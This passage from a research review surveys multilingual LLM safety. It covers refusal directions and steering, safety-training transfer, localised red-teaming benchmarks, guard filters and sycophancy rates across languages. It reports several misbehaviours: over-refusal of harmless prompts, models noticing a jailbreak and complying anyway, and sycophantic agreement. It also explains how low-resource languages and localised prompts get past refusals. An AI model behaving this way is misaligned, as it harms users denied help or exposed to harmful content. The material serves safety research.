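| Korean | 29.2 | 23.4 | 7.9 |
| Yoruba | 82.9 | 74.0 | 56.6 |

A refusal direction estimated from English prompts influenced refusal in every other language tested, in models from four families. A direction from German, Chinese or Thai worked about as well as the English one. The directions were roughly parallel, which explains why one can replace another. *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) reports a similar transfer between English and Arabic, though its strength varied by model. The results also fit a statistical analysis by Zhang and colleagues, in which refusals of quite different harms mostly rose and fell together.

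Wang and colleagues limit their claim to "safety-aligned" languages, meaning those where the model already refuses reliably. They apply the term loosely, since Qwen2.5-7B failed to refuse 21% of the Thai prompts, yet Thai still supplied a working refusal direction. When they strengthened the English direction in Gemma, the share of unrefused prompts fell to zero in most languages but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

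If the directions are nearly the same, something else must explain the language gap. Wang and colleagues propose that the models separate harmful from harmless prompts less cleanly outside English. They measured this with a silhouette score, which is near 1 when two groups of points are compact and far apart and near 0 when they overlap. In Llama, the score was 0.50 for English and between 0.22 and 0.32 for German, Thai, Yoruba and Chinese. Harmful prompts that the model answered lay between the refused prompts and the harmless ones.

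The silhouette score is not a reliable guide to which languages are safe. Yoruba scored higher than German in both Llama and Qwen, although the models refused far fewer harmful prompts in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues attribute this mismatch to harmful Yoruba prompts lying close together but not far from the harmless ones.

### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Wang and colleagues had only one language that was clearly short of text, Yoruba, so they could not tell whether it was unusual or typical. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Anastasiia Ivanova of LMU Munich repeated their method with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. Belarusian is closely related to Russian, Bashkir is a Turkic language with about 1.1 million native speakers, and Tajik is closely related to Persian but written in Cyrillic. Bashkir and Tajik belong to class 1 in the scheme by Joshi and colleagues,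 one class below Yoruba.

Qwen2.5-14B failed to refuse 4.9% of the harmful prompts in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. These figures include every answer that isn't a refusal, even off-target ones, so they overstate the harm. In Belarusian, only about 16% of the answers were harmful.

Ivanova then took a direction from each language and measured its influence on refusal in the others. A model that refuses almost nothing in Tajik has little refusal to influence, so the table gives each effect as a share of the largest possible effect, calculated from the rates Ivanova reports. A value of 1 means the direction controls refusal completely, 0 means it has no effect, and a negative value means the effect was the opposite of the one expected.

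| Direction from | On English | On Belarusian | On Bashkir | On Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Belarusian | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Bashkir | 0.0 | 0.3 | −1.3 | −0.9 |
| Tajik | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

Ivanova concludes that universality is a matter of degree. Directions from languages where the model mostly refuses carry over widely, while those from Bashkir and Tajik do not reliably influence refusal in any language, including their own. The Bashkir results support this. The Tajik direction had no effect on Tajik, but it influenced Belarusian about as much as the Belarusian direction influenced Tajik. The last two columns are also based on few prompts, since the model refused only about 69 of the 572 prompts in Bashkir and 46 in Tajik.

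The Bashkir direction may have failed because it was estimated from too few prompts. Before estimating a direction, Wang and colleagues discarded harmful prompts that the model was not inclined to refuse. If Ivanova did the same, few Bashkir prompts would have been left, and their average would be noisy. The failure would then mean that the model refuses too rarely in Bashkir for researchers to measure how it refuses.

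When Ivanova strengthened the English refusal direction, the share of refused prompts rose from 12% to 59% in Bashkir and from 8% to 57% in Tajik. So the model can refuse in these languages through the same direction as in English, but harmful prompts alone rarely trigger it. This doesn't show whether the model recognises harm in Tajik, because strengthening the direction can make a model refuse even harmless requests.

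Ivanova also found that refusal may depend on different layers in different languages. At layer 30, where the English direction worked best, the Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to it. The two were most alike at layers 35 to 40, while the Tajik direction was closest to the English one at layers 20 to 25. Checking only the layer that works best for English could therefore miss refusal signals in other languages.

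The experiment covers one model, and the prompts are machine translations. Ivanova checked them using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian, and says the check was weakest for Bashkir. If the Bashkir prompts were garbled, they may not have contained a harmful request for the model to refuse.

### Harm that registers without a refusal

Rashad Aziz and colleagues tried to separate the two faults directly in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*. They extended the prompts from Wang and colleagues to 23 languages, ten high-resource, seven medium-resource and six low-resource (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba). In each language, they tested the three models in the first table above on 572 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones. The models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource languages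 and 43.9% in low-resource languages.

| Model | Harmful refused, high-resource | Harmful refused, low-resource | Harmless refused, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% | 70.3% | 10.1% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 83.5% | 32.5% | 5.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 28.8% | 13.5% |

In some languages, Qwen refused harmless prompts about as often as harmful ones. It refused 43.5% of harmful Yoruba prompts and 39.8% of harmless ones, so most of its refusals in Yoruba had little to do with harm. In Amharic, it refused about 5% of each.

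Next, Aziz and colleagues estimated one direction from all ten high-resource languages and scored the prompts in the other languages along it. In most of the 23 languages, including several where the models seldom refused, a randomly chosen harmful prompt had a better than 85% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would give 50%. But harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower on average than those in high-resource languages, as in the invented Yoruba example. Strengthening the direction restored refusal in many low-resource languages, but these needed more strengthening than English or German.

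They used this to improve refusal. A small classifier predicts from the activations whether a prompt is harmful, and the model's tendency to refuse is strengthened or weakened accordingly. With 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples per language to help set the classifier's threshold, refusal of harmful prompts in the six low-resource languages rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, and over-refusal rose from 9.8% to 12.7%. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed. The models probably already contained some information about harm in these languages, since so few examples helped this much.

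*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found similar results in a model of a different design, a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each word. A simple classifier identified a prompt's language from the activations 99.6% of the time at the first layer, 40% at the eleventh and 96% at the eighteenth. Guessing would be right 17% of the time. The middle of the network therefore largely drops the language and keeps the content. The model detects harm there, about equally well in each language, and produces the refusal in later layers through a change in its activations that is almost unrelated to the detection. It can therefore detect harm equally well across languages but still refuse more reliably in some than in others.

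### How much the model recognises

Aziz and colleagues chose a title that is stronger than their evidence. In the text, they conclude only that a complete absence of information about harm cannot explain many of the failures.

The harmless prompts in these sets are everyday instructions, while the harmful ones ask for help with crimes, hacking and the like. A direction that separates the two groups may therefore reflect a prompt's subject as much as the user's intent. A model could recognize from one or two familiar Amharic words that a prompt concerns weapons without detecting whether the user wants to build one or report one. A better test would include harmless questions about dangerous subjects.

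Nawal and colleagues offer the clearest evidence that small models often don't understand harmful requests in lower-resource languages. They asked four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to summarise, in English, the goal of a harmful request. The models summarised the goal correctly for 99.2% of the English requests but for only 10.0% to 48.4% of those in four lower-resource languages. A model that cannot summarise a request's goal is unlikely to have fully recognised the harm, though it may have detected a dangerous subject.

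Abigail Oppong and colleagues contradict Aziz and colleagues more directly in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*. They tested models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. For each language they computed the difference between harmful and harmless prompts and measured how much of the English refusal direction it contained. A value of 100% would mean the difference was as large along the English direction as it is in English. Nearly every combination of model and language was below 10%, and several were negative. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at about 27%. Prompts that native speakers had adapted to local settings gave almost the same results as literal translations.

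A negative value means that harmful prompts scored lower than harmless ones on average. For Amharic, Oppong and colleagues found this in Llama and, with literal translations, in Qwen, while Aziz and colleagues found scores well above chance in every low-resource language. The choice of layer can't explain the conflict in Qwen, because one group used layer 16 and the other layer 15. The prompts are a more likely cause. Oppong and colleagues used questions from Do-Not-Answer, which includes many milder risks, whereas most of Aziz and colleagues' prompts are blatantly harmful. Oppong and colleagues also derived their direction from English alone, and a direction pooled from ten languages may be less specific to English. They add that models break Amharic words into many fragments, which may distort the activations for reasons unrelated to safety.

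Oppong and colleagues also estimate that the models had only about a 1% chance of starting a standard refusal in the four languages. That estimate counts only a fixed set of phrases, so it misses refusals that are worded differently or written in an unexpected language. In the test by Aziz and colleagues, Llama refused 38.6% of harmful Swahili prompts.

Both faults are probably common, in proportions that depend on the model. Aziz and colleagues sorted the harmful prompts that each model still answered after their repair. In Gemma, the classifier had mistaken 93.7% of these prompts for harmless ones, so the harm was not clear enough. In Qwen, the classifier had recognized 67.8% as harmful, but the model answered them even with its tendency to refuse strengthened. Llama's were split almost evenly between the two faults.

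If a model answers a harmful request because it doesn't detect the harm, improving its ability in that language should help, as the transfer view predicts. If it detects the harm and answers anyway, that improvement may only make its harmful answers more useful, and the developer has to adjust the point at which the model refuses.

Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, examined smaller components than a single direction. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into thousands of separate features, most of them inactive for any given prompt. They looked for the features most closely tied to harmful answers in eight languages, including English, German, Hindi and Indonesian, in Llama, Qwen and Gemma. The languages shared some of these features, but how many and at which layers depended on the model. In the last third of Qwen's layers, Arabic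 and Russian shared about half of their main harm features, while English shared at most an eighth with any other language. English was the most isolated language in all three models.

A mechanism can be common to many languages and still look different in English, so English may be a poor standard case. But Upadhyaya and Sikdar compared only the top five features per language at each layer, and none of their languages is low-resource. English directions do influence refusal in other languages, so the languages may share something outside those top five features.

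Repairs are also riskier when safety is mixed with language, because a change that makes one model safer in every language may cause another to reply in the wrong language. When Upadhyaya and Sikdar replaced Vietnamese safety features with Chinese ones, Llama still answered in Vietnamese, but the share of Vietnamese lines in Qwen's answers fell by 61 percentage points.

### Safety training in one language

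*Safe at the Margins* (Lim, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 3% of the example conversations Meta used to fine-tune Llama 3 were in languages other than English. If refusal training transfers across languages, English training should still strengthen refusal in all of them.

An early experiment had discouraging results. In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2-7B, which had not yet had any safety training, on safety examples they had machine-translated into five high-resource languages and five low-resource ones, including Hausa, Igbo and Urdu. The table gives the percentage of on-target answers that were harmful.

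| Version of Llama 2-7B | High-resource | Low-resource | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 77.4 | 80.4 | 3.0 |
| Trained on good answers in ten languages | 57.4 | 70.6 | 13.2 |
| Further trained on preferences in ten languages | 66.0 | 78.0 | 12.0 |
| Meta's own chat version | 35.6 | 57.0 | 21.4 |

Before safety training, the model was almost equally harmful in every language. The gap between languages appeared with the safety training, even when every language had the same amount of training data, so a shortage of safety examples can't be the whole cause. In the third row, the model learned from a second program that scored its answers. That program picked the better of two answers 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages and 49.4% of the time in low-resource ones, which is no better than chance.

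Shen and colleagues blame the first stage of training for including too little text in these languages. Their main test of this is weaker than they suggest. They repeated the safety training on a version of Llama 2 that had been trained on more multilingual text, and its rate of harmful answers was 2.4 points lower in both low-resource and high-resource languages, so the gap between them stayed at 13.2 points. Poor machine translation of the training examples could also have contributed to the gap, and the experiment did not rule this out.

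More recent work finds much more transfer, at least within Europe. Krasnodębska and colleagues took versions of Llama 3.1 that other people had trained or modified not to refuse, and trained them to refuse again using their set of refusal examples in twelve languages. They divided the languages into six larger ones, such as English and Spanish, and six smaller ones: Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers.

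| Safety training data | 8B, larger languages | 8B, smaller languages | 70B, larger languages | 70B, smaller languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8 | 59.0 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
| English only | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| Eleven languages without English | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| All twelve languages | 1.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

In the 70-billion-parameter model, English-only training cut the average unsafe-answer rate from 67.9% to 5.12%, so most of the effect carried over to other languages. Training in all twelve languages left a rate of 0.47%. Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English training is not enough to ensure safety in other languages. That is fair for Slovenian and Slovak, where the rates after English-only training were still 19.8% and 13.5%.

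The twelve-language set was also larger than the English-only set, with 34,668 examples against 2,889, so some of its advantage may come from its size. And retraining a model that once refused differs from giving a model its first safety training. Some of what Llama had learned about refusing probably survived the removal, and English examples may have been enough to restore it in several languages.

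In separate runs, the smaller model was trained on each language alone. Training on English was among the most effective, with no more than 6.2% unsafe answers in any language. Training on Latvian was among the least effective, with 8.1% unsafe answers in Latvian and 35.0% in English. Training carried over best between related languages, such as Polish and Czech or Portuguese and Spanish. These results resemble Ivanova's finding that directions carry over much better from languages the model handles well than from those it handles badly.

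The transfer had another drawback in the smaller model. After English-only training, the share of its answers in the language of the question fell by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. A refusal in English is safe in that it contains no harmful content, but a Slovak user may not be able to read it. The 70-billion-parameter model kept answering in the right language. General knowledge scores barely changed in either model.

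Krasnodębska and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, although all their examples reward refusing. Work on Singlish, a creole of English with words from Chinese, Malay and Tamil, suggests that over-refusal can be a serious problem. Lim and colleagues compared several methods of training a model based on Llama 3-8B on Singlish forum posts, half of them toxic. The table's first column gives the percentage of toxic Singlish prompts that got a toxic answer, the second the percentage of harmless Singlish prompts the model refused, and the third the rate of toxic answers on ToxiGen, a test in standard English.

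| Training | Toxic answers, Singlish | Harmless prompts refused | Toxic answers, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5 | 0.2 | 19.5 |
| Good answers only | 9.8 | 1.2 | 9.8 |
| Preferences between answers to toxic prompts only | 7.4 | 69.4 | 6.1 |
| Good answers, then ratings that include harmless prompts | 8.7 | 1.0 | 5.9 |

Safety training in Singlish carried over to English, which is not surprising for a creole so close to it. But training only on toxic prompts made the model refuse most harmless ones, so its low rates of toxic answers are weak evidence that it had learned to recognise toxicity. The best method also trained on harmless prompts, which suggests that transfer experiments need to test on them too.

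Some researchers now aim safety training at the parts of a model that languages share. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) identified pathways in Llama 3.1-8B that carry safety information in several languages and trained only those. Safety also improved in languages left out of the training, while training an equally large random set of pathways did not have the same effect. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) proposes computing a small change to the model's weights, without retraining, to move its activations for harmful prompts in low-resource languages towards the patterns that lead to refusal in English. Both methods assume that the model understands the request well enough for them to work, and the Tajik and Amharic results cast doubt on this for some languages.

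### Small open-weight models

All the evidence here about the inside of models comes from open-weight models, because outsiders can't read the activations of closed ones. Most of these models have 7 to 14 billion parameters, and most are from 2024. The largest, Llama 70B, appears only in the training experiments. The leading closed models now refuse at nearly the same rate in English, Bengali and Swahili, so the failure these experiments try to explain may be rare in them.

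In tests by Nawal and colleagues, closed models and models with 27 to 31 billion parameters mostly refused in every language, while smaller models often misunderstood the requests. The two groups differ in safety training as well as size. The answers alone don't show whether the models that refused in Swahili used a mechanism they learned in English or also had safety training in Swahili.

OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B behaves as a model with one refusal mechanism for all languages might. Krasnodębska and colleagues found that it gave unsafe answers to at most 2% of the prompts in each of their twelve languages, and that it almost always refused with the same short apology in English. Its parameters are public, so researchers could check whether the same internal mechanism produces that apology in all twelve languages.

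## Whether harms are the same in every country

Even if a model refuses through the same mechanism in every language, it refuses only the requests it classifies as harmful, and what is harmful depends partly on the country. Flag burning, for example, can be protected speech in one country and a crime in another (Kim, Lim et al., 2026, *CAGE*). Some of the local sensitivities in *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi et al.) concern laws against blasphemy, insulting a monarch or taking photographs in certain places. Others concern manners, such as not throwing away bread in Türkiye. Stereotypes also differ. Americans tend to link drug use with poverty, while Koreans tend to link it with wealth, so a test built on American stereotypes would miss the Korean one.

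Some harms are hard to spot without local knowledge. *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collects Taiwanese scams, rumours and insults, including the rumour that shrimp and lemon juice together produce arsenic and the political insult "Green Taliban". In a Korean example from *KSAFE-MM*, a model falsely linked North Korea to the May 18 Democratic Uprising of 1980.

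### What a translation keeps

Choi, Lim and Kim (2026) show the difference between translating and localising in *Culturally-Adapted Red-Teaming Across East and Southeast Asian Contexts*. One of their English prompts asks for an article that calls Black people in New York lazy. The Korean translation asks for the same article, still about New York. The request remains hateful, but few people in Korea would type it.

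To localise the prompt, a language model first replaces the group, the place and the insult with blanks. It then fills the blanks with material that local experts gathered from news, laws and online forums. The intention is the same in each version, but the Korean one targets people from the Gyeongsang region, the Thai one people from Isan, and the Khmer one Vietnamese people.

Choi, Lim and Kim used GPT-4.1 to score each prompt's local context from 0 to 3. The translations averaged 0.17 across Korean, Japanese, Thai and Khmer, while the localised prompts averaged between 1.40 and 2.51. Translated prompts also lack the slang, euphemisms and religious or political references that, according to Gaikwad, often convey harm in another language.

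Comparing translated prompts with localised ones shows the effect of the setting. To measure the effect of the language, and whether the two interact, researchers also need to test the local scenario in English.

### Language and setting in ROK-FORTRESS

Lee and colleagues built ROK-FORTRESS, published in May 2026, to separate the two effects. (ROK stands for Republic of Korea.) It has 1,235 tasks: 389 on chemical, biological, nuclear and explosive weapons, 382 on crime, 370 on political violence and 94 on military or infrastructure secrets. They took 739 tasks from FORTRESS, an earlier English benchmark, and in-house experts wrote the rest. Each task has a harmful prompt that uses a jailbreak, a harmless prompt with similar keywords, and up to seven yes-or-no questions about what a harmful answer would contain.

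In 565 tasks, the prompt isn't tied to a country, so each task has one English and one Korean version. The other 670 mention particular people, places or institutions, and each has four versions, in English or Korean and with an American or a Korean setting. Native Korean speakers translated the tasks and replaced the American details with comparable Korean ones, without AI tools.

This test scores answers by severity, whereas most tests count an answer as either safe or unsafe. Each yes-or-no question about an answer has a weight of 1 for generic information, 2 for help with planning or getting around controls, and 3 for details that could lead directly to serious harm. A refusal scores 0. Any other answer's score is the combined weight of the questions with a "yes", as a percentage of the total weight. For example, if a task has six questions with weights of 3, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1, an answer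 that gets a "yes" on one question of weight 3 and one of weight 1 scores 4/12, or 33%. A panel of three judge models from Korean, American and Chinese companies decided each question by majority vote.

Lee and colleagues tested ten general models and four from Korean companies. Average risk scores ranged from 6 for the safest model to 51 for the least safe.

| Change | Tasks | Average fall in risk score | Models with a lower score |
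|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, no local details | 565 | about 10 points | 12 of 14 |
| American to Korean setting | 670 | about 4 points | 14 of 14 in English, 11 of 14 in Korean |

The researchers had expected the opposite, that a Korean setting would get past safeguards tuned to Western threats. The language effect was largest in Mistral Large 3, at 28 points, and appeared in all four kinds of harm. The exceptions were Qwen 3 and Gemini 3 Pro. In two of the Korean models, K-EXAONE and Kanana 2, switching the language to Korean lowered the score by 7 to 8 points less when the scenario already had a Korean setting, so the effects of the two changes partly overlapped. The models as a group showed no such interaction.

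Errors by the judge models probably don't explain the result. Human labels on 97 tasks showed a difference in the same direction for all five models checked, although it was statistically significant for only two.

### Two explanations for safer answers in Korean

One explanation is that testers had repeatedly refined the attack prompts against American models (Gemini, GPT, Claude and Llama), mostly in an American setting. A jailbreak can depend on exact wording, pacing and cultural detail, so translation may stop it from working even if the request stays the same.

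Lee and colleagues tested this with the plain requests described earlier, which contain no jailbreak. In Korean, the closed models complied 4.5 points less often and the general open-weight models 6 points more often. These changes largely cancelled out, so the average across all models fell by only 0.9 points. Among the Korean models, HyperCLOVA X complied 15 points less often and Kanana 2 about 7 points less, while the other two barely changed.

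The average of 0.9 can't be compared directly with the earlier 10 points, because the first is a share of requests answered and the second is a severity score. Models answered only 9.6% of the plain requests, which leaves little room for a large drop. The reversal in the open-weight models is better evidence. With jailbreaks, their scores were 13.7 points lower in Korean, so most of their apparent safety in Korean probably came from attacks that had stopped working. The closed models' scores dropped about 4 points with jailbreaks and 4.5 without, so tuned attacks can't explain the drop.

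The second explanation is that Korean itself makes models more likely to refuse. Refusals of harmless prompts also rose in Korean, in some cases to about double the English rate. A closed model that looks safer in Korean may therefore just be refusing more often, including when Korean speakers ask for help with homework or news summaries.

Over-refusal doesn't fully explain the difference between languages. When Lee and colleagues counted only the harmful prompts that a model had answered, 12 of the 14 models still gave significantly less harmful content in Korean. They also read the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. In roughly a third of the cases where two versions of a task had different outcomes, the model had noticed the trick in its reasoning and complied anyway. This was more common when the Korean version was safer (36.8%) than when it was less safe (20.5%).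 Lee and colleagues think that models working in Korean may act more reliably on a threat they have noticed. Another possibility is that the models know fewer technical details in Korean, which would also lower the scores of the answers they do give.

The experiment covers one pair of languages and one pair of countries. None of its jailbreaks were originally written in Korean, so its main scores are weak evidence of what a determined Korean-speaking attacker could get from a model.

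### Localised prompts that get more unsafe answers

Kim and colleagues found the opposite with KorSET, a Korean benchmark. They took English prompts from six well-known collections and rebuilt them around Korean laws, court cases and news. They compared these prompts with plain translations and with fixed templates that people had filled with Korean names and places. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers to requests without a jailbreak.

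| Model | Translated | Korean names in templates | Fully localised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 28.2 | 31.9 | 43.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.6 | 16.6 | 25.3 |
| Gemma 2-9B | 14.6 | 9.3 | 20.1 |
| EXAONE 3.5-7.8B | 11.9 | 13.9 | 23.1 |

Full localisation raised the rate by about 11 points on average, while the templates, which added only Korean names, raised it by less than 1. Most of the rise therefore came with the detailed local material.

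Detail might make any prompt more effective, so Kim and colleagues also compared vague and detailed prompts in both languages. Adding American detail to the English prompts cut Llama's rate of unsafe answers from 16.7% to 8.6%, while adding Korean detail to the Korean prompts raised it from 32.4% to 43.8%. They conclude that Llama recognises a detailed American threat but misses a detailed Korean one. However, the other two models, Gemma and EXAONE, became less safe with detail in both languages.

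A larger problem with their estimate of the effect of culture is that the language and the setting change together. They subtract the rate for detailed American prompts in English from the rate for detailed Korean prompts in Korean. The difference is 35 points for Llama and 1 for EXAONE, which the Korean company LG developed with a strong focus on Korean. This fits the idea that local knowledge protects a model, but better safety training in Korean would produce the same numbers.

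Choi, Lim and Kim applied the method to all four of their languages, with 500 translated and 500 localised prompts in each. Localised prompts got more unsafe answers in all 16 combinations of language and model, by 9.3 points on average. The rise was 11.8 points in Thai, 9.1 in Korean, 8.5 in Khmer and 7.9 in Japanese. These results give *CAGE* limited independent support, because both papers come from the Seoul company Datumo and use the same procedure and judge model.

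Some of the translated prompts were also no longer harmful. Choi, Lim and Kim scored how well each prompt matched the harm it was meant to test, from 0 to 5. In the toxic language category, Japanese translations averaged 0.56, against 4.25 for the localised prompts. Answering a prompt that contains hardly any toxicity isn't unsafe, so part of the 14-point rise in the unsafe-answer rate for that category came from repairing the prompts. In Thai, though, localisation slightly worsened the match in the same category, and the unsafe-answer rate still rose by 10 points.

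Localised prompts got more unsafe answers on average, but fewer in four of the 48 combinations of language and kind of harm. The largest drop was 15.5 points, for Korean misinformation. For illegal activities, localisation raised the rate of unsafe answers by 21.3 points in Korean but lowered it by 9.2 points in Khmer.

*KSAFE-MM*, which pairs Korean text with images, reports that unsafe answers rose from 29.4% with the English originals to 38.2% with culturally adapted Korean prompts. That comparison changes the language as well as the cultural content. A closer comparison on one model, Qwen3-VL 8B, showed a rise of only 2.7 points, partly because the researchers found a cultural element to replace in only 8 to 10% of the prompts.

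The researchers therefore built a second set around Korean controversies. Nine of the twelve models gave fewer unsafe answers to this set than to the general one, which seems to contradict the first result. They warn against attributing the difference to culture, because the two sets also differ in their images and question formats. The Korean-made HyperCLOVA X THINK gave the fewest unsafe answers to the Korean set (10.4%), but it refused 51% of the time.

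### Filters built for other places

Developers also use safety filters, separate models that read a conversation and flag harmful content. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight filters on African material. The test began with questions from health workers, lawyers, religious leaders and other experts in six African countries. GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules for a good answer to each question, and other models wrote one conversation that followed the rules and one that broke them. The researchers translated everything into African languages with Google Translate and discarded poor translations, which left 2,307 test items in ten languages. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for five of the eight filters.

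| Filter | All in English | African-language conversation, English rules | All in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97 | 85 | 78 |
| CultureGuard 8B | 87 | 70 | 67 |
| DynaGuard 8B | 82 | 68 | 75 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 58 | 61 | 61 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50 | 45 | 38 |

Abdullahi and colleagues call the last column "full localization", but the scenarios are African in every column and only the language changes. The filter's fall from 97 to 78 therefore reflects the change in language. It doesn't show that local scenarios are harder than translated ones, although Gaikwad cites it as evidence that they are. The first column suggests that the best filter handles African scenarios in English well, at least when it has explicit rules to apply and the conversations come from other models.

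The Taiwanese test does cover local content. It has 200 harmful prompts and 200 harmless ones that resemble them, such as a message spreading the shrimp rumour and one debunking it. Hsu and colleagues trained their own filter, Breeze Guard, starting from a model already trained on a great deal of Taiwanese Mandarin. Breeze Guard's F1 score was 0.17 higher overall than that of Granite Guardian 3.3, IBM's general filter of the same size, and 0.66 higher on scams. It scored slightly lower on two English tests.

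A gain of 0.66 means that the general filter missed most of the scams or raised many false alarms. Hsu and colleagues argue that training on safety examples can't supply knowledge of a society that the underlying model lacks. Their comparison can't confirm this, because Breeze Guard differs from Granite Guardian in both its underlying model and its safety examples. They also built the test and the training data around the same six kinds of harm, which favours their filter. *XL-SafetyBench* gives another reason not to assume that local models are safer. Among 27 local models, those that gave fewer unsafe answers tended to give more irrelevant or incoherent ones (correlation −0.81).

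A more constructive approach is to tell a model what a good answer looks like in a particular country. *Korean Culture into LLM Alignment* (2026) builds on *CAGE* with guidelines, based on Korean law and social norms, for each kind of harm. Three leading models write answers that fit the guidelines, and the researchers use the answers for safety training.

### One word in English and Persian

In July 2026, the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, published *Lost in Translation*, a test of chatbots in Persian. It put eight questions about the Iran war and antisemitism to GPT-5, Gemini 3 Fast, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1, asking each question ten times in each language. That makes 640 answers, though ADL reports 800.

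One question was whether American behaviour towards Iran had been "Jewlike". Gemini consistently identified the term as antisemitic in English, but in Persian, where the equivalent is a common derogatory adjective, it mostly discussed strategy and national interests. The other models also hedged more in Persian. The ADL found the English answers better for every model.

ADL separates gaps in interpretation, such as not naming a slur, from gaps in knowledge. It suggests that Persian text uses the slur far more often than it criticises it, and that models copy this pattern. Gaps in knowledge are easier to judge. Several Persian answers treated a war that had already begun as hypothetical, and ChatGPT gave nearly 300 links in English and none in Persian.

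The evidence is limited despite the number of answers. ADL reports no scores, its analysts read the Persian answers in machine translation, and a native speaker checked 20 of them. ADL applied what it calls a Western framework for identifying antisemitism, though Persian speakers reviewed the questions and findings. It also asked the same questions in both languages, so the test shows more about the effect of language than of setting. The test does catch a failure that a refusal rate would miss, because the better answer usually explains what is wrong with the question rather than refusing it.

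### Why the directions differ

Lee and colleagues call their results and those of *CAGE* complementary, pointing to differences in the kinds of harm, how the prompts were made and how answers were scored. Scoring is the least convincing of these explanations, because the Korean answers still came out safer when Lee and colleagues rescored their own data with a simple rule that counted an answer as unsafe if any question got a "yes".

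The difference in the models tested matters more. The main comparisons in *CAGE* and its successor used small open-weight models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, while ROK-FORTRESS covered leading closed models and large open-weight ones. On plain requests, even the large open-weight models became less safe in Korean. Much of the conflict between the findings on language could therefore disappear if both groups tested the same models, but so far no model appears in both main comparisons.

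The effect of the setting probably depends most on what the researchers put into the prompt. ROK-FORTRESS swaps an American facility for a Korean one and keeps everything else the same. The closest equivalent in *CAGE*, templates with Korean names, had almost no effect on average. The large increases in *CAGE* came when it added real local detail, which changes the request itself. This would also explain why moving the scenario from one country to another lowered the risk in the test by Neuwinger and colleagues.

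The kind of harm explains less than one might expect. In Choi, Lim and Kim's Korean results, localisation raised the rate for violence and extremism by only 0.6 points and lowered the rate for government and company secrets by 3. Both categories are close to subjects in ROK-FORTRESS. But the rate for security threats, which include weapons, rose by 19.5 points.

### What a translated test can show

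A translated test is enough for some harms, since bomb instructions are as dangerous in South Korea as in the United States. Nearly half of the ROK-FORTRESS tasks contain no local details. But because the task list started in English, this share doesn't measure how much of the harm in Korea is specific to Korea.

A translated test can't measure the unsafe-answer rate for local requests, and the studies above conflict on whether that rate is higher or lower than on translated prompts. So no standard correction will turn a translated score into a local one. A translated test may not identify the safest model either. Gemma 3 had the lowest unsafe-answer rate on translated prompts in all four languages that Choi, Lim and Kim tested, but Qwen2.5 was safer on localised prompts in Korean and Thai.

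These results support the localisation view, but localised tests require local experts to collect and review the material. Choi, Lim and Kim also warn that a fixed collection becomes outdated as new scams and controversies appear.

Most localised benchmarks lack an English version of their local scenarios. Without one, testers can't tell whether a model fails because it doesn't know what *jeonse* fraud is or because it handles Korean badly, and the two problems need different fixes.

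## Findings beyond refusal: sycophancy, values and agents

Most safety tests in languages other than English, whether translated or localised, measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. Researchers who test models in English also study whether models flatter their users, what values they express, how they behave when they can use tools, and whether developers can delete dangerous knowledge from them. Researchers have started to repeat this work in other languages, but often with only one or two experiments on each topic.

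### Sycophancy in 38 languages

The largest test comes from Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*. They prepared prompts on 33 topics, from entertainment to illegal activities, and used translation models to put them into 38 languages. With each prompt came two ready-made replies, one endorsing the user's premise and one disagreeing or refusing. The six open-weight models in the test, with 7 to 24 billion parameters, wrote nothing themselves. Shah and colleagues calculated which reply each model found more probable:

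S = (1/N) × [log P(t₁) + log P(t₂) + … + log P(t_N)]

Here t₁ to t_N are the tokens of the reply, the words or pieces of words that a model processes one at a time, and each P is the probability the model gives to that token after the prompt and the tokens before it. Dividing by N keeps long replies from scoring lower just because of their length. If the agreeing reply scores −1.2 and the disagreeing one −1.5, the result counts as sycophantic. The table gives the share of sycophantic results. The last column covers five languages, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese, that hardly appear in the data developers use for the later stages of training.

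| Model | High-resource | Low-resource | Nearly absent from later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
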